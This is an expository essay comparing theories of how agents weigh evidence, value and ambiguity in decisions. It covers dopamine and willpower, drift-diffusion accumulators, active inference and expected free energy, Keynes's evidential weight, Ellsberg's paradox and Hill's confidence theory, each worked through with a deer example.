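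Alexander suggests that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, represents the amount of evidence. Stimulants such as Adderall increase dopamine in the frontal cortex, where he locates most conscious reasoning. This strengthens the case for homework relative to the bids from the reward learner and the prior on stillness. It would also explain why people who abuse stimulants can become overconfident. Antipsychotics reduce dopamine. People on low doses may feel a little less willpower, while people on the very high doses that doctors once used might sit motionless, without getting up even to eat. In his theory, neither reasoning nor instinct could then produce enough evidence to overcome the prior.

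The theory is informal: Alexander argues from general medical knowledge and from what it feels like to struggle with a task, and he doesn't report an experiment that compares his explanation with a rival one. He introduced the idea that dopamine represents confidence in an earlier post, Slate Star Codex's *Guyenet On Motivation*, as the first thing that came to him after thirty seconds. That post also includes a simpler explanation from the writer Stephan Guyenet, who thinks high dopamine makes the basal ganglia more sensitive to all bids and so lowers the threshold for acting. Both explanations fit the finding that mice without dopamine sit almost motionless, but eat, drink and run about when researchers replace it. The case for Alexander's version rests mainly on tasks such as homework, since a lower threshold for everything should help people start computer games as much as essays.

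### What dopamine seems to do

Research on dopamine supports part of this theory. The classical view is that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. This explains learning well, but not why people with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons, find it hard to start voluntary movements. Bogacz tries to explain both in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*. In his model, a habit system supplies a prior over actions, and a goal-directed system supplies the probability of the desired reward given each action. The brain combines the two by Bayes' rule, which gives the more certain system more influence. This is close to Alexander's contest between old tendencies and new reasons, although Bogacz's prior favours habits rather than stillness.

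The two accounts disagree about dopamine. Suppose a hungry rat sees a lever that delivers food. In Bogacz's model, the rat knows that a reward is available but has no plan to get it, so its dopamine rises and makes neurons in the striatum more excitable. As a suitable plan forms, the reward the rat expects approaches the reward available, and dopamine falls. If dopamine represented the evidence for an action, it should instead be high once the rat has found a good plan. Bogacz also assigns different errors to different groups of dopamine neurons. Those in the habit system respond when the animal does something unusual, regardless of the reward. His model has reproduced known findings in simulations but still needs direct tests. Even so, it shows that dopamine could be necessary for action, and Bayes' rule could describe how the brain plans, without dopamine measuring evidence.

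### Weighting the bids

Kaj Sotala, who explains failures of willpower as conflicts between "subagents" in the mind, replied to Alexander that their theories might not really differ. In Sotala's version, subsystems also send bids to the basal ganglia, but a bid's strength depends both on how probable it is that the action is the best one and on how important the subsystem's concern is in that situation. Immediate survival, for example, counts for more than idle exploration. He argued that this is an implicit expected utility calculation, with utilities that evolution and culture have shaped.

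The deer shows how much this changes. If each bid is only the probability that the action will turn out best, drinking wins by 0.95 to 0.05. If each bid is also multiplied by what is at stake, the bids are:

flee: 0.05 × 100 = 5

drink: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

The deer flees, and the winning margin of 4.05 equals the difference between the two expected values. With two actions and two states, the margin always equals this difference if the weight is the amount the agent would lose by taking the other action.

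That condition is stricter than "importance" suggests. Suppose the predator is so close that fleeing would only improve the outcome from −100 to −98. Survival is as important as ever, but fleeing now deserves a bid of only 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, and the deer might as well drink. A subsystem that bid according to the size of the danger would get this wrong. Watching, which is never the best action in either state, would receive no bid at all. It can compete only if its bid is its whole expected value, 0.425 by the earlier figures. (Rules for combining bids from separate goals raise problems of their own.)

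Sotala's reply seems arithmetically right to me, and it also fits the source of Alexander's metaphor. In the passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Guyenet describes how different regions of the brain of the lamprey, a primitive fish, bid for control of its muscles. The strength of each bid represents how valuable the behaviour appears at that moment. Alexander replaced value with evidence when he borrowed the metaphor.

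### Is this Bayes' rule?

Other commenters questioned whether the theory is Bayesian. One pointed out that Bayes' rule has no free dial for how much evidence counts against the prior. We can write such a dial as an exponent g:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ᵍ

Bayes' rule requires g to be 1. If a drug raised g to 2, the rustle would count as 100 to 1 evidence for a predator instead of 10 to 1, and the deer's probability of a predator would be 0.34 instead of 0.05. A second commenter replied that an agent can start with different assumptions about how closely observations track the truth, which has a similar effect. The first commenter agreed, but noted that this changes the agent's prior assumptions, so it isn't a separate setting.

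Bogacz and Gurney make the same point more exactly. Their model multiplies the raw evidence by a gain, and the correct gain depends on how reliable the evidence is: it equals the difference between the average evidence for a right and a wrong option, divided by the variance of the noise. In their simulations, too high a gain did not slow decisions if the threshold was adjusted to keep the error rate at 1 per cent. With an unchanged threshold, however, extra gain would make the agent act sooner on less information. A stimulant that worked this way throughout the brain should make people hasty rather than studious, so Alexander's explanation depends on the drug strengthening conscious reasoning more than the other processes.

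The other main objection was that the theory leaves unclear which hypothesis the evidence is for. If it is "this is the best thing to do", a commenter observed, people should learn how far to trust each source. Someone who ignores their own reasoning and regrets it should then have more willpower next time. But if the hypothesis is "this is what I will end up doing", the same lapse would be evidence that reasoning usually loses, and willpower should fall. Alexander's post refers to the "highest-value" task, which favours the first reading. That still doesn't settle the deer's choice, because "highest value" could mean the highest actual value or the highest expected value.

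### Where payoffs enter an accumulator

An accumulator can account for payoffs in its starting point, its drift or its threshold, with different effects. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* expresses the optimal rule as a pair of thresholds on the log posterior odds, so a prior belief moves the starting point. Unequal stakes can also move it.

After the rustle, the deer is 7.2 decibans short of the break-even point, the odds above which drinking has the higher expected value. If we measure from that point, the deer starts at −7.2, and four silent spells bring it to about +1. If the deer is so thirsty that a safe drink is worth 6, the break-even point falls by 7.8 decibans, so the deer starts at +0.6 with the same evidence about the predator.

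If a payoff enters through the drift, its effect grows with time. Suppose that instead of starting 7.2 decibans behind, the deer subtracted an extra 1.8 after every spell. The penalty would be the same after four spells, but after eight it would have doubled to 14.4, even though an attack would be no more harmful. So if the agent knows how informative each observation is, fixed stakes belong in the starting point.

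Payoffs should affect the drift, the rate at which evidence accumulates, when the agent is gathering evidence about those payoffs. Bond, Rasero and colleagues (2023), in *Competing neural representations of choice shape evidence accumulation in humans*, simulated the basal ganglia and connected regions in a task with two targets. One target gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and these rates swapped every ten trials. The drift rose with the better target's believed advantage and fell sharply after a swap. In the simulated circuit, evidence accumulated most slowly when activity for the two actions overlapped most. Brain scans of people doing a similar task showed the same relationship, though scans are too slow to track how evidence accumulates within a single choice.

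The distance to the thresholds should depend on how much reward another observation could gain and how much the delay would lose. *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain* models a chooser that receives a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for an error. When it believes both answers are about equally likely, either one risks the penalty, so it keeps sampling. *Time-varying decision boundaries* calculates the thresholds that maximise reward per unit of time and finds that they depend on the difficulty of the task and the delays between trials. *Consistent Implementation of Decisions in the Brain* notes that raising the starting activity of all the competing neurons is equivalent to lowering the threshold, so a brain could get the same effect with fixed thresholds, although the proof covers only linear models.

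### Evidence about value

In the rat's task, the evidence was about which lever was correct. When someone chooses between two lunches, both may be good, and the uncertainty is about how good each one is. In *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) worked out how an agent should accumulate evidence of this kind. Their agent starts with a belief about how rewarding such options usually are. It then receives a stream of noisy readings of each option's reward, for example by thinking about the lunches one after another, and loses an amount c of reward for every second it spends.

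The agent updates its estimate of each reward by Bayes' rule. If its initial belief has a mean of m and a variance of p, and the noise has a variance of q per second, then after t seconds with a total reading of x its estimate is

(m ÷ p + x ÷ q) ÷ (1 ÷ p + t ÷ q).

Suppose the agent's initial estimate m is 5, and both that estimate and each one-second reading have a variance of 4. A reading of 8 in the first second moves the estimate from 5 to 6.5. At every moment, the agent compares the value of deciding now with the value of waiting. The value of deciding is the higher of its two current estimates. The value of waiting is the value it expects after a little more evidence, minus a penalty for the extra time. The agent keeps deliberating while waiting has the higher value, which is the Bellman equation applied to deliberation.

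Tajima and colleagues found that the best policy depends only on the difference between the two estimates. Adding 10 to both rewards increases the value of deciding and of waiting equally, so it doesn't change which is better. A drift-diffusion model that tracks the difference can therefore make the best possible choices. But its thresholds must move closer together over time, because the agent learns less from each second of evidence than from the one before. In the example, the first second halves the variance of each estimate from 4 to 2, while the tenth reduces it only from 0.40 to 0.36.

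Such an agent stops for a different reason from an agent that wants to be confident. Suppose the two lunches still have equal estimates after some thought, so the agent's chance of picking the better one is exactly one half. This table gives the average amount it would gain if it could learn both rewards perfectly:

| Seconds of thought | Chance of picking the better lunch | Average gain from perfect knowledge |
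|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

An agent that needed to be 90 per cent sure would continue thinking in every row. An agent that accumulates evidence about value will stop once the possible gain no longer justifies the time, because by then a mistake would cost it very little. Evidence still drives the choice, but the agent ranks the lunches by expected reward. (Experimenters can separate evidence about value from evidence about which item suits the task by asking people to pick the worst item.)

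Absolute rewards matter too when the agent faces many such choices in a limited time. Each second, the agent then loses c plus the average reward it could have earned elsewhere in that second. The thresholds should therefore close faster in a richer environment. People sometimes take surprisingly long to choose between two attractive foods, which is not necessarily irrational. Tajima and colleagues point out that participants in one such experiment had to make a fixed number of choices with no time limit, so they gained nothing by hurrying.

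The match with drift-diffusion fails under other assumptions. If the agent's utility is not proportional to the reward, the difference between the two estimates may not be enough to determine when to stop. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* explains that absolute values can affect the speed of a two-way choice if delay shrinks future rewards by a proportion instead of subtracting a fixed amount per second. With three or more options, Tajima, Drugowitsch and colleagues, in *Optimal policy for multi-alternative decisions*, found that the best thresholds are curved and change over time. A fairly simple circuit can still implement them if it scales each option's activity by the total and adds an urgency signal that grows over time.

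## The case that value is evidence

An accumulator can gather evidence about how good an option is, but something else has to determine what counts as good. Friston and colleagues, who identified value with the logarithm of model evidence in 2012, argue that an agent doesn't need a separate definition of good. An animal drinks because its model leads it to expect water, and drinking makes the expectation come true. Active inference therefore has no reward function. Perception and action both maximise evidence for the model.

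### Surprise and free energy

To calculate the surprise of an observation o, −ln P(o), an agent has to add up the probabilities of all the hidden states of the world that could have produced o. This is easy for a deer with one bush and two possibilities, but a real animal faces far too many. It can instead use variational free energy, which requires only its current beliefs and its model:

F = Σ Q(s) × ln(Q(s) ÷ P(o, s))

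Here s is a hidden state, such as "predator", Q(s) is how probable the agent currently thinks it is, and P(o, s) is the probability that the model gives to the state and the observation together. The same quantity can also take this form:

F = −ln P(o) + D(Q ‖ P(s | o))

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. In this formula it compares the agent's belief with the correct posterior, so free energy can never be lower than surprise. For the deer that has just heard a rustle, the numbers are:

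| Deer's probability of a predator | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (it ignores the rustle) | 0.034 | 3.173 | 3.207 |
| 0.05 (it follows Bayes' rule) | 0 | 3.173 | 3.173 |
| 0.5 (it panics) | 0.830 | 3.173 | 4.003 |

The deer can lower its free energy to 3.173 by improving its beliefs, but no further, because the rustle has already happened. Only action can change what it observes next. In Friston and colleagues' scheme, the agent adjusts its beliefs to minimise the free energy of its current observation, and chooses the action whose next observation will have the lowest free energy on average.

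### Rewards rewritten as expectations

For model evidence to guide the deer's choice, its preferences have to enter the model as prior beliefs. A common recipe makes the prior probability of each outcome proportional to the exponential of its payoff. With payoffs of 1 for a safe drink, 0 for fleeing and −100 for an attack, the deer expects a safe drink with probability 0.73, flight with probability 0.27 and an attack with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. The surprise of each outcome is then 0.31, 1.31 and 101.31. Drinking has an average surprise of 5.36 and fleeing has a surprise of 1.31. The difference is 4.05, exactly the difference between the two expected values, so a deer that avoids surprise will flee. (Whether the match survives when the agent infers its actions depends on how it does the inference.)

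Friston and colleagues go further and write a whole policy into the model. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state. Suppose the best policy at the pool has the deer flee after a rustle. The deer's model then includes the belief that after a rustle it will find itself running. Standing still would give it improbable sensations, which it can avoid by running. Friston and colleagues show that such an agent acts exactly as it would under the optimal policy. But somebody still has to find the optimal policy before it can be written into the deer's model, usually by solving the Bellman equation.

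They also argue that prior beliefs can specify behaviour that values can't. If each state has a value and the agent always moves towards higher values, it can never travel in a loop, just as nobody can walk round a circuit that is uphill all the way. Walking and handwriting involve such loops. The argument works against values that depend only on the agent's state, but it doesn't rule out expected value in general. The Bellman equation also allows rewards for actions, so an agent rewarded for each step of a patrol may go round it for ever.

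A more basic difficulty is that a deer that really gave an attack a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴ would have no reason to be careful. Later versions of active inference therefore use one distribution to predict what will happen and another to describe what the agent would like to happen. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, state that the preference distribution, which they assume the agent already has, is separate from the agent's model of the world. This weakens the claim that value is evidence, because the agent maximises how probable its observations would be if the world followed its preferences. A high score gives it no reason to think that its beliefs about predators are true.

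### A weak car and a moving eye

Friston and colleagues illustrate the theory with two simulations. In the mountain car problem, a car has to park on one side of a valley, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so the car must first go up the opposite side to gain momentum. The simulation divided the car's positions and velocities into 1,024 states and allowed five levels of push. The agent knew how the car moved, and its only preference was a prior belief that after 16 steps the car would be standing still at the parking place. It worked backwards from this belief to the pushes that would make it come true. The car first moved away from the goal and then reached it, following a path close to the one the agent had anticipated.

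So an agent's belief about where it will end up can be enough to make it take a detour. An agent that maximised expected value, rewarded only for being parked at the last step, could find the same detour. The mountain car is normally a test of learning, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their agent had already learned how its world works. The simulation shows that preferences can be translated into beliefs, but not that doing so improves the agent's choices.

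The other simulation has no external goal. An agent looks at a picture through a small window and has to work out whether it shows an upright, an inverted or a rotated face. Before each eye movement, it calculates how certain it would be if it looked at each of 1,024 locations, and it moves to the best one. After eight movements it was confident that the face was upright. It looked mostly at the eyes and nose, but it also looked once at the forehead, which has no distinctive features. An inverted face would have its nose there and a rotated face its left eye, so finding nothing was evidence against both. (Friston and colleagues had added a rule that discouraged the agent from looking again at places it had just seen, which helped to bring the forehead to the top of its list.)

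The simulated agent has a prior belief that it will look wherever looking will most reduce its uncertainty. A defender of expected value can explain the same eye movements if identifying the picture is useful, because Good's theorem implies that free information is worth having when it can improve a later choice. But the simulated agent looks around even when nothing depends on what the picture is.

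### Expected free energy

From 2015 onwards, researchers in active inference combined preferences and curiosity in one score for plans, called expected free energy. In the form that van Oostrum and colleagues use, it is

G(plan) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[D(Q(s | o, plan) ‖ Q(s | plan))]

where E means the average over the observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and C(o) is the prior probability that expresses how much it prefers observation o. The first term is the average surprise under the agent's preferences. The second subtracts the expected information gain, which is how far an observation will move the agent's beliefs about hidden states on average. Low scores are better.

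Van Oostrum and colleagues show that the score also equals risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable its observations would be even if it knew the hidden state.

Suppose our deer can now visit one of two pools. The pool it knows has water on 70 per cent of days. The deer thinks the other pool, which is new to it, is equally likely to be fed by a spring, with water on 90 per cent of days, or only by rain, with water on 10 per cent. Its preference is a prior probability of 0.8 for finding water and 0.2 for finding none, which corresponds to a payoff of 1.39 for water and 0 for a dry pool.

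| | Known pool | New pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of water | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward | 0.970 | 0.693 |
| Average surprise under the preferences | 0.639 | 0.916 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.368 |
| Expected free energy | 0.639 | 0.548 |

The deer would learn nothing at the known pool. At the new pool, finding water would raise its probability of a spring from 0.5 to 0.9, and finding none would lower it to 0.1. Either result gives an information gain of 0.368, which outweighs the lower expected reward, so the new pool has the better score. In active inference an agent usually chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G), so this deer would choose the new pool only about 52 per cent of the time.

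The result depends on how strongly the deer prefers water. If its prior for finding water were above about 0.86, the known pool would rank first. Expected free energy in effect fixes the exchange rate between information and payoff at one to one, with information measured in natural logarithms.

An agent that maximises expected value has no fixed rate, because information is worth only what it adds to later choices. A deer that wanted to find water as often as possible would also start with the new pool if it had at least four visits to make, because it could keep going back if it found water there. With three visits or fewer, it would stay with the known pool. The deer in the table favours the new pool even if it will never drink in this valley again. That may appeal to someone who values knowledge for its own sake, but it is probably the wrong choice for a very thirsty deer on its last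 visit.

### The charge of circularity

In their 2012 paper, Friston and colleagues mainly object that expected value is circular. Optimal behaviour is behaviour that maximises value, but they argue that value is just whatever optimal behaviour maximises. Saying that an animal maximises value would then explain nothing about what it does.

The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who infers an animal's values from its behaviour and then uses them to explain the same behaviour. It doesn't apply when the values come from elsewhere. We might estimate from a deer's choices at one pool that an attack is a hundred times as bad as a safe drink is good. We can then predict that the deer will flee from another pool whenever the chance of a predator there exceeds 1 in 101, and that prediction could be false. The charge also doesn't apply to an engineer who writes a robot's reward function,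 because the engineer sets the values rather than inferring them from the robot's behaviour.

Prior beliefs raise the same problem. If our only reason to think the deer expects water with probability 0.8 is that it goes looking for water, we have replaced one circular explanation with another. Friston and colleagues mention Wald's complete class theorem and point out that different combinations of prior beliefs and costs can produce the same decisions. They also accept that every policy that is optimal under some set of priors has a corresponding cost function. We therefore can't tell from the deer's choices whether it has rewards or expectations.

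Their answer is that the priors come from self-organisation, the process by which living things maintain their own order. The argument has several steps:

1. A living thing survives only if it stays within a small range of states. A deer must keep its temperature and its water content within narrow limits, for example.
2. Its sensations must therefore have low entropy, which means that they must be fairly predictable in the long run.
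3. Entropy is average surprise. If the proportion of time that the animal spends in each state settles down to a fixed probability, its surprise averaged over a long life equals this entropy.
4. An animal that lasts will therefore behave as if it were minimising surprise under a model in which the states typical of its kind are probable.
5. Predictable sensations are not enough if they reveal little about the world, since hidden states could still vary dangerously. The animal should therefore also expect to act in ways that reduce its uncertainty about hidden states.

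Friston and colleagues add that the priors themselves can improve over longer periods. They suggest that natural selection works like statistical model comparison, keeping the models with the most evidence.

This gives some preferences a source outside the behaviour they explain. We can find out what temperature keeps a deer alive without watching what it chooses. But the first step is about survival, while natural selection favours reproduction, and the two can conflict. A stag in the mating season, for example, eats little and fights rivals that may injure it.

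How often an animal is in a state can also differ from how much it wants to be there. Friston and colleagues define the value of an observed state as the logarithm of the probability that the animal will occupy it. If a stag spends a third of its life chewing the cud and one hour a year mating, chewing has a value of −1.1 and mating −9.1. A defender can reply that the stag's expectations change with the season, so that mating is probable under its model in autumn. That is reasonable, but if we choose each season's expectations to fit what stags do, we are doing what Friston and colleagues criticise in theories of value.

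### The dark room

A well-known objection to the theory is that an agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens, and stay there. But animals don't behave like this.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. Our deer expects water, so a dark cave without water would give it a surprise of 1.61 on every visit, compared with an average of 0.64 at the known pool. A blind cave fish's model may predict a dark, quiet place, and the fish does stay there.

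The reply is correct, but it depends entirely on the priors, and it works only if ordinary learning doesn't change them. If the deer moves to a valley where it finds water on one day in five, its prior of 0.8 for water gives it an average surprise of 1.33. If it came to expect water one day in five, its average surprise would fall to 0.50. Lowering its expectations this way would greatly improve the evidence for its model without getting it any more water, just as moving into the dark room would, though more slowly.

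Deer that adapted to thirst in this way would have died, so evolution can explain why the expectation of water doesn't adjust. Friston and colleagues could count this as model selection on a longer timescale. But for the individual deer, a belief that stays fixed whatever the deer observes and guides it towards some outcomes and away from others has the same function as a preference.

Another reply is based on information. Suppose that the deer doesn't care about water and gives both outcomes a prior of 0.5. The cave and the known pool then each have an expected free energy of 0.69, because the deer learns nothing from either. The new pool has an expected free energy of 0.33, so the deer would leave the cave to explore even without any preferences. This reply doesn't depend on what the deer's priors favour, but it assumes that a surprise-minimising agent should seek information, and the theory's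 supporters disagree about whether that follows.

### Is expected free energy a free energy?

The standard argument for expected free energy starts from the principle that everything about an organism minimises free energy. The organism must therefore expect its plans to minimise future free energy, because expecting to follow any other kind of plan would contradict the principle. Since it doesn't know what it will observe, it has to use an expected value.

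Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the general approach but argue that it leads to a different formula. Ordinary free energy compares a belief formed after an observation with the agent's model, and it is never lower than surprise. They construct a quantity with both properties for future observations and call it the free energy of the future. Written side by side, the two scores differ in one place:

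free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P*(o, s)]

expected free energy = E[ln Q(s | plan) − ln P*(o, s)]

P* is the agent's model with its preferences built in. The first formula uses the agent's belief after the observation, and the second uses its belief before the observation. The two formulas differ by exactly the expected information gain.

The change reverses the role of information. Free energy normally includes a penalty for moving beliefs away from their starting point, which stops an agent from reading too much into one observation. The free energy of the future keeps this penalty, whereas expected free energy rewards the agent for changing its beliefs. At the new pool, the deer's predicted observations score 0.548 for their fit to its preferred model, and the penalty for learning adds 0.368. The total of 0.916 is the average surprise under the deer's preferences, so the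 deer gains nothing from the information and should go to the known pool. If the agent's inference is accurate, expected free energy is lower than this average surprise, and the agent widens the gap by seeking information. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term was built into expected free energy and doesn't follow from minimising free energy.

They still want agents to explore, so they propose another objective, which they call the free energy of the expected future. It is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. This too contains the information term, but it also gives credit for observations that remain unpredictable when the agent knows the hidden state. Applied to the two pools, with preferences about water only, the three scores are:

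| Objective (lower is better) | Known pool | New pool | Preferred pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.639 | 0.916 | Known |
| Expected free energy | 0.639 | 0.548 | New |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.028 | 0.223 | Known |

The third objective favours the known pool because water on 70 per cent of days is close to the deer's preferred 80 per cent. It would give a pool that always has water a score of 0.223, no better than the new pool, because by its measure "always" is as far from 80 per cent as "half the time" is. This is odd, since a thirsty animal should prefer the pool that always has water. It also shows that choosing between these formulas means choosing how the agent should behave, and calling them all free energies doesn't settle that choice.

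Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, also finds that the standard formula is not the expected value of a free energy. Deriving it requires two approximations. The first is that beliefs about hidden states do not change after an observation. The second is that the agent's model equals its future beliefs multiplied by its preferences. The first approximation is hard to accept here, because if it were exactly true, the information gain from any observation would be zero. Kenny recommends dropping expected free energy and using one divergence for both perception and action.

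### Epistemic priors

Recent work tries to restore the link by adding "epistemic priors" to the agent's model instead of changing the formula. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) credits the idea to De Vries and colleagues, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) develops it in full. The agent in the 2026 paper has three priors besides its ordinary beliefs and preferences. It considers plans more probable if they leave many future states open, states more probable if they lead to predictable observations, and observations more probable if they would teach it about unknown features of its world.

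They prove that the ordinary free energy of this enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a penalty for changing its beliefs and a constant. An agent can therefore plan by the same kind of calculation it uses to perceive. The epistemic priors also change the agent's behavior. In a simulated maze where a cue reveals which arm contains the reward, the agent with these priors looked at the cue in all 200 trials, while agents with the same preferences but without the priors never did.

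The two pools illustrate the method. Their average surprises, 0.639 for the known pool and 0.916 for the new one, favour the known pool. Suppose the deer also has a prior belief that it is exp(0.368), or 1.44, times as likely to visit the new pool as the known one. Adding the negative logarithm of this factor to the new pool's score lowers it by 0.368, to 0.548. This is the new pool's expected free energy, and formally the deer is only doing inference.

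But the same method would recover almost any behaviour. If we wanted the deer to favour pools that lie to the north, we could give it a prior belief that it will go north, and its behaviour would again minimise the free energy of its model. The proof shows that a model with the right priors exists, but gives no reason why an agent should have those priors rather than others. Nuijten and colleagues say openly that they constructed the priors so that the free energy would separate into the desired terms.

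The priors are also unusual as beliefs. An ordinary prior is fixed before the agent starts to reason about an observation, but these depend on the agent's conclusions, so it has to adjust both together until they agree. Because the model changes along with the agent's beliefs about the future, the agent isn't maximising the evidence for a single fixed model. Nuijten and Lukashchuk show that replacing two of the three priors with a single different one leaves the objective unchanged, and that using the epistemic priors is equivalent to adding certain entropy terms to the free energy of the original model. These results make the priors look more like a way of writing an objective than like something the agent believes.

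This work answers the complaint that active inference needs one kind of calculation for perception and another for planning. It responds to Millidge and colleagues' objection by restating the choice of objective as a choice of priors. Justifying that choice would require an independent argument that agents should value information at this rate. The argument from self-organisation is the obvious candidate, but it supports only a general tendency to reduce uncertainty and doesn't determine how much water a thirsty deer should give up to do so.

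## The case for the amount of evidence

Active inference gives an agent a reason to gather information, but an agent often has to choose between an option it knows well and one it knows little about, with no chance to learn more first. If both have the same payoffs and probabilities, they have the same expected value. Some philosophers, economists and charity analysts think the agent may still have good reason to prefer the option it knows well.

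### Keynes's doubt

John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) contains a short chapter on evidential weight, which he called the weight of arguments. Relevant new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes compares an urn that holds black and white balls in equal numbers with one that holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for that figure has more weight in the first.

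Weight is the amount of evidence behind a probability, not the chance that the probability is correct. A deer that has heard 20 rustles and one that has heard 2,000 can both put the chance of a predator at 0.05, and both be right given what they have heard. More weight also doesn't always mean a narrower range of possibilities. Suppose a quantity could be any whole number from 5 to 9, and new evidence rules out 6 and 7. The weight has increased, but the remaining possibilities (5, 8 and 9) may be further apart on average than before.

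Keynes could compare the weights of two arguments only in special cases, chiefly when they have the same conclusion and one includes all the evidence of the other. Peden (2018) writes in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* that philosophers still have no accepted measure of weight. He defends Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure it by the imprecision of the probability that the evidence supports.

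Keynes thought it plausible that weight should affect action, but he found it hard to think of a clear example and wasn't sure that the idea had "much practical significance". He considered Jacob Bernoulli's maxim that we should use all the information we have, and John Locke's that we should get all the information we can. We have to stop gathering information somewhere, and Keynes saw no principle that determined where. (Good and others later supplied one by working out the value of an observation. We should stop when the next observation is worth less than the resources it would take.) But neither maxim helps when one option is bound to remain obscure, and Keynes thought that this obscurity should make some difference to the choice.

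He even wrote down a formula. If a good has probability p, q is 1 − p, and w is a weight between 0 and 1, the agent multiplies the size of the good by

2pw ÷ ((1 + q)(1 + w)).

An even chance of a good worth 100 then counts for 33 if the weight is 1 and for 22 if the weight is one half. Keynes had little faith in this or any similar formula. He suspected that no calculation from probability and goodness can replace the agent's fresh judgement about what it ought to do. He returned to the subject in his *General Theory*. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that he warned there against relying heavily on "very uncertain" matters and explained that he did not mean very improbable ones.

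### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Forty years after the *Treatise*, the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg found the kind of clear example that Keynes had lacked. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the possible bets pay as follows:

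| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. They knew that bet I had a one-third chance of winning and bet IV a two-thirds chance. The chance of winning bet II could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, and that of bet III anywhere from one third to one.

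These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, bets I and II pay the same, and so do bets III and IV, so the yellow column should make no difference to either choice. Without that column, III is the same bet as I, and IV is the same as II, so a person who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. No set of probabilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Preferring I to II implies that red is more probable than black, but preferring IV to III implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and hence that black is more probable than red.

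Ellsberg tried the bets on some of the leading theorists of his day. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the axioms. Howard Raiffa was drawn to violate them but felt guilty about it. Others thought the matter over and kept their choices. Savage himself was among them, at least when Ellsberg last asked him, although he had found it easy to correct his own circular preferences. This is awkward for his defence of his postulates as rules that people would want to follow after reflection.

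Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity. It depends on the amount of information, but also on its type, its reliability and how far the sources agree, so a person with many conflicting reports may face as much ambiguity as a person with none. He proposed that people average the expected payoff under their best estimate of the probabilities with the lowest expected payoff under any probabilities they consider reasonable. The more confident they are in the estimate, the more weight they give the first payoff. If the weights are equal and the best estimate is 30 balls of each colour, bets I to IV are worth about $33, $17, $50 and $67, which matches the common choices.

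A defender of expected utility can point out that a coin toss sometimes removes ambiguity. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and a person may bet on either colour. If the person lets a fair coin pick the colour, the chance of winning is one half, whatever is in the urn. Ellsberg knew about this trick and designed his questions to exclude it. The trick shows that some aversion to ambiguity is a mistake, but it needs a pair of opposite bets, and few decisions outside the laboratory provide one; a deer, for example, can't choose to gain from a predator's presence.

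### Higher stakes, more confidence

Some rules for ambiguous choices consider only the worst probabilities that the agent can't exclude. Such a rule is as cautious about a dollar as about a billion dollars. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) avoids this with the maxim that the larger the stakes, the more confidence an agent needs in a probability judgement before using it in a decision. In one of Hill's examples, a governor deciding about a factory relies on an estimate that some probability is at most 1 in 100,000. He isn't confident enough in the same estimate to use it in a decision about genetically modified crops, where an error could do far more damage.

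Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, explains how the theory works:

1. The agent has several sets of probabilities, one inside another. The smallest set contains its best estimate, and each larger set adds probabilities that it considers less plausible.
2. Each set corresponds to a level of confidence. The agent holds a judgement at that level if the judgement is true under every probability in the set, so fewer judgements survive as the sets grow.
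3. A "cautiousness coefficient" assigns a set to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. It expresses how cautious the agent is, much as a utility function expresses what the agent wants.
4. The agent applies a rule for choosing with a set of probabilities. It may rank each action by the lowest expected utility that any probability in the set gives it, or it may prefer one action to another only if every probability in the set favours it.

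Two deer at a quieter pool illustrate the version that uses the lowest expected utility. Both estimate the chance of a predator at 0.005, which gives drinking an expected value of about 0.5. An attack would be so harmful that each deer relies only on judgements it holds with high confidence. A newcomer to the valley is highly confident only that the chance lies between 0.001 and 0.02, while an older deer is highly confident that it lies between 0.004 and 0.006. The lowest expected value of drinking is −1.02 for the newcomer and 0.39 for the older deer, so the newcomer flees and the older deer drinks. With less at stake, both could rely on their best estimate and would rank the actions by ordinary expected value.

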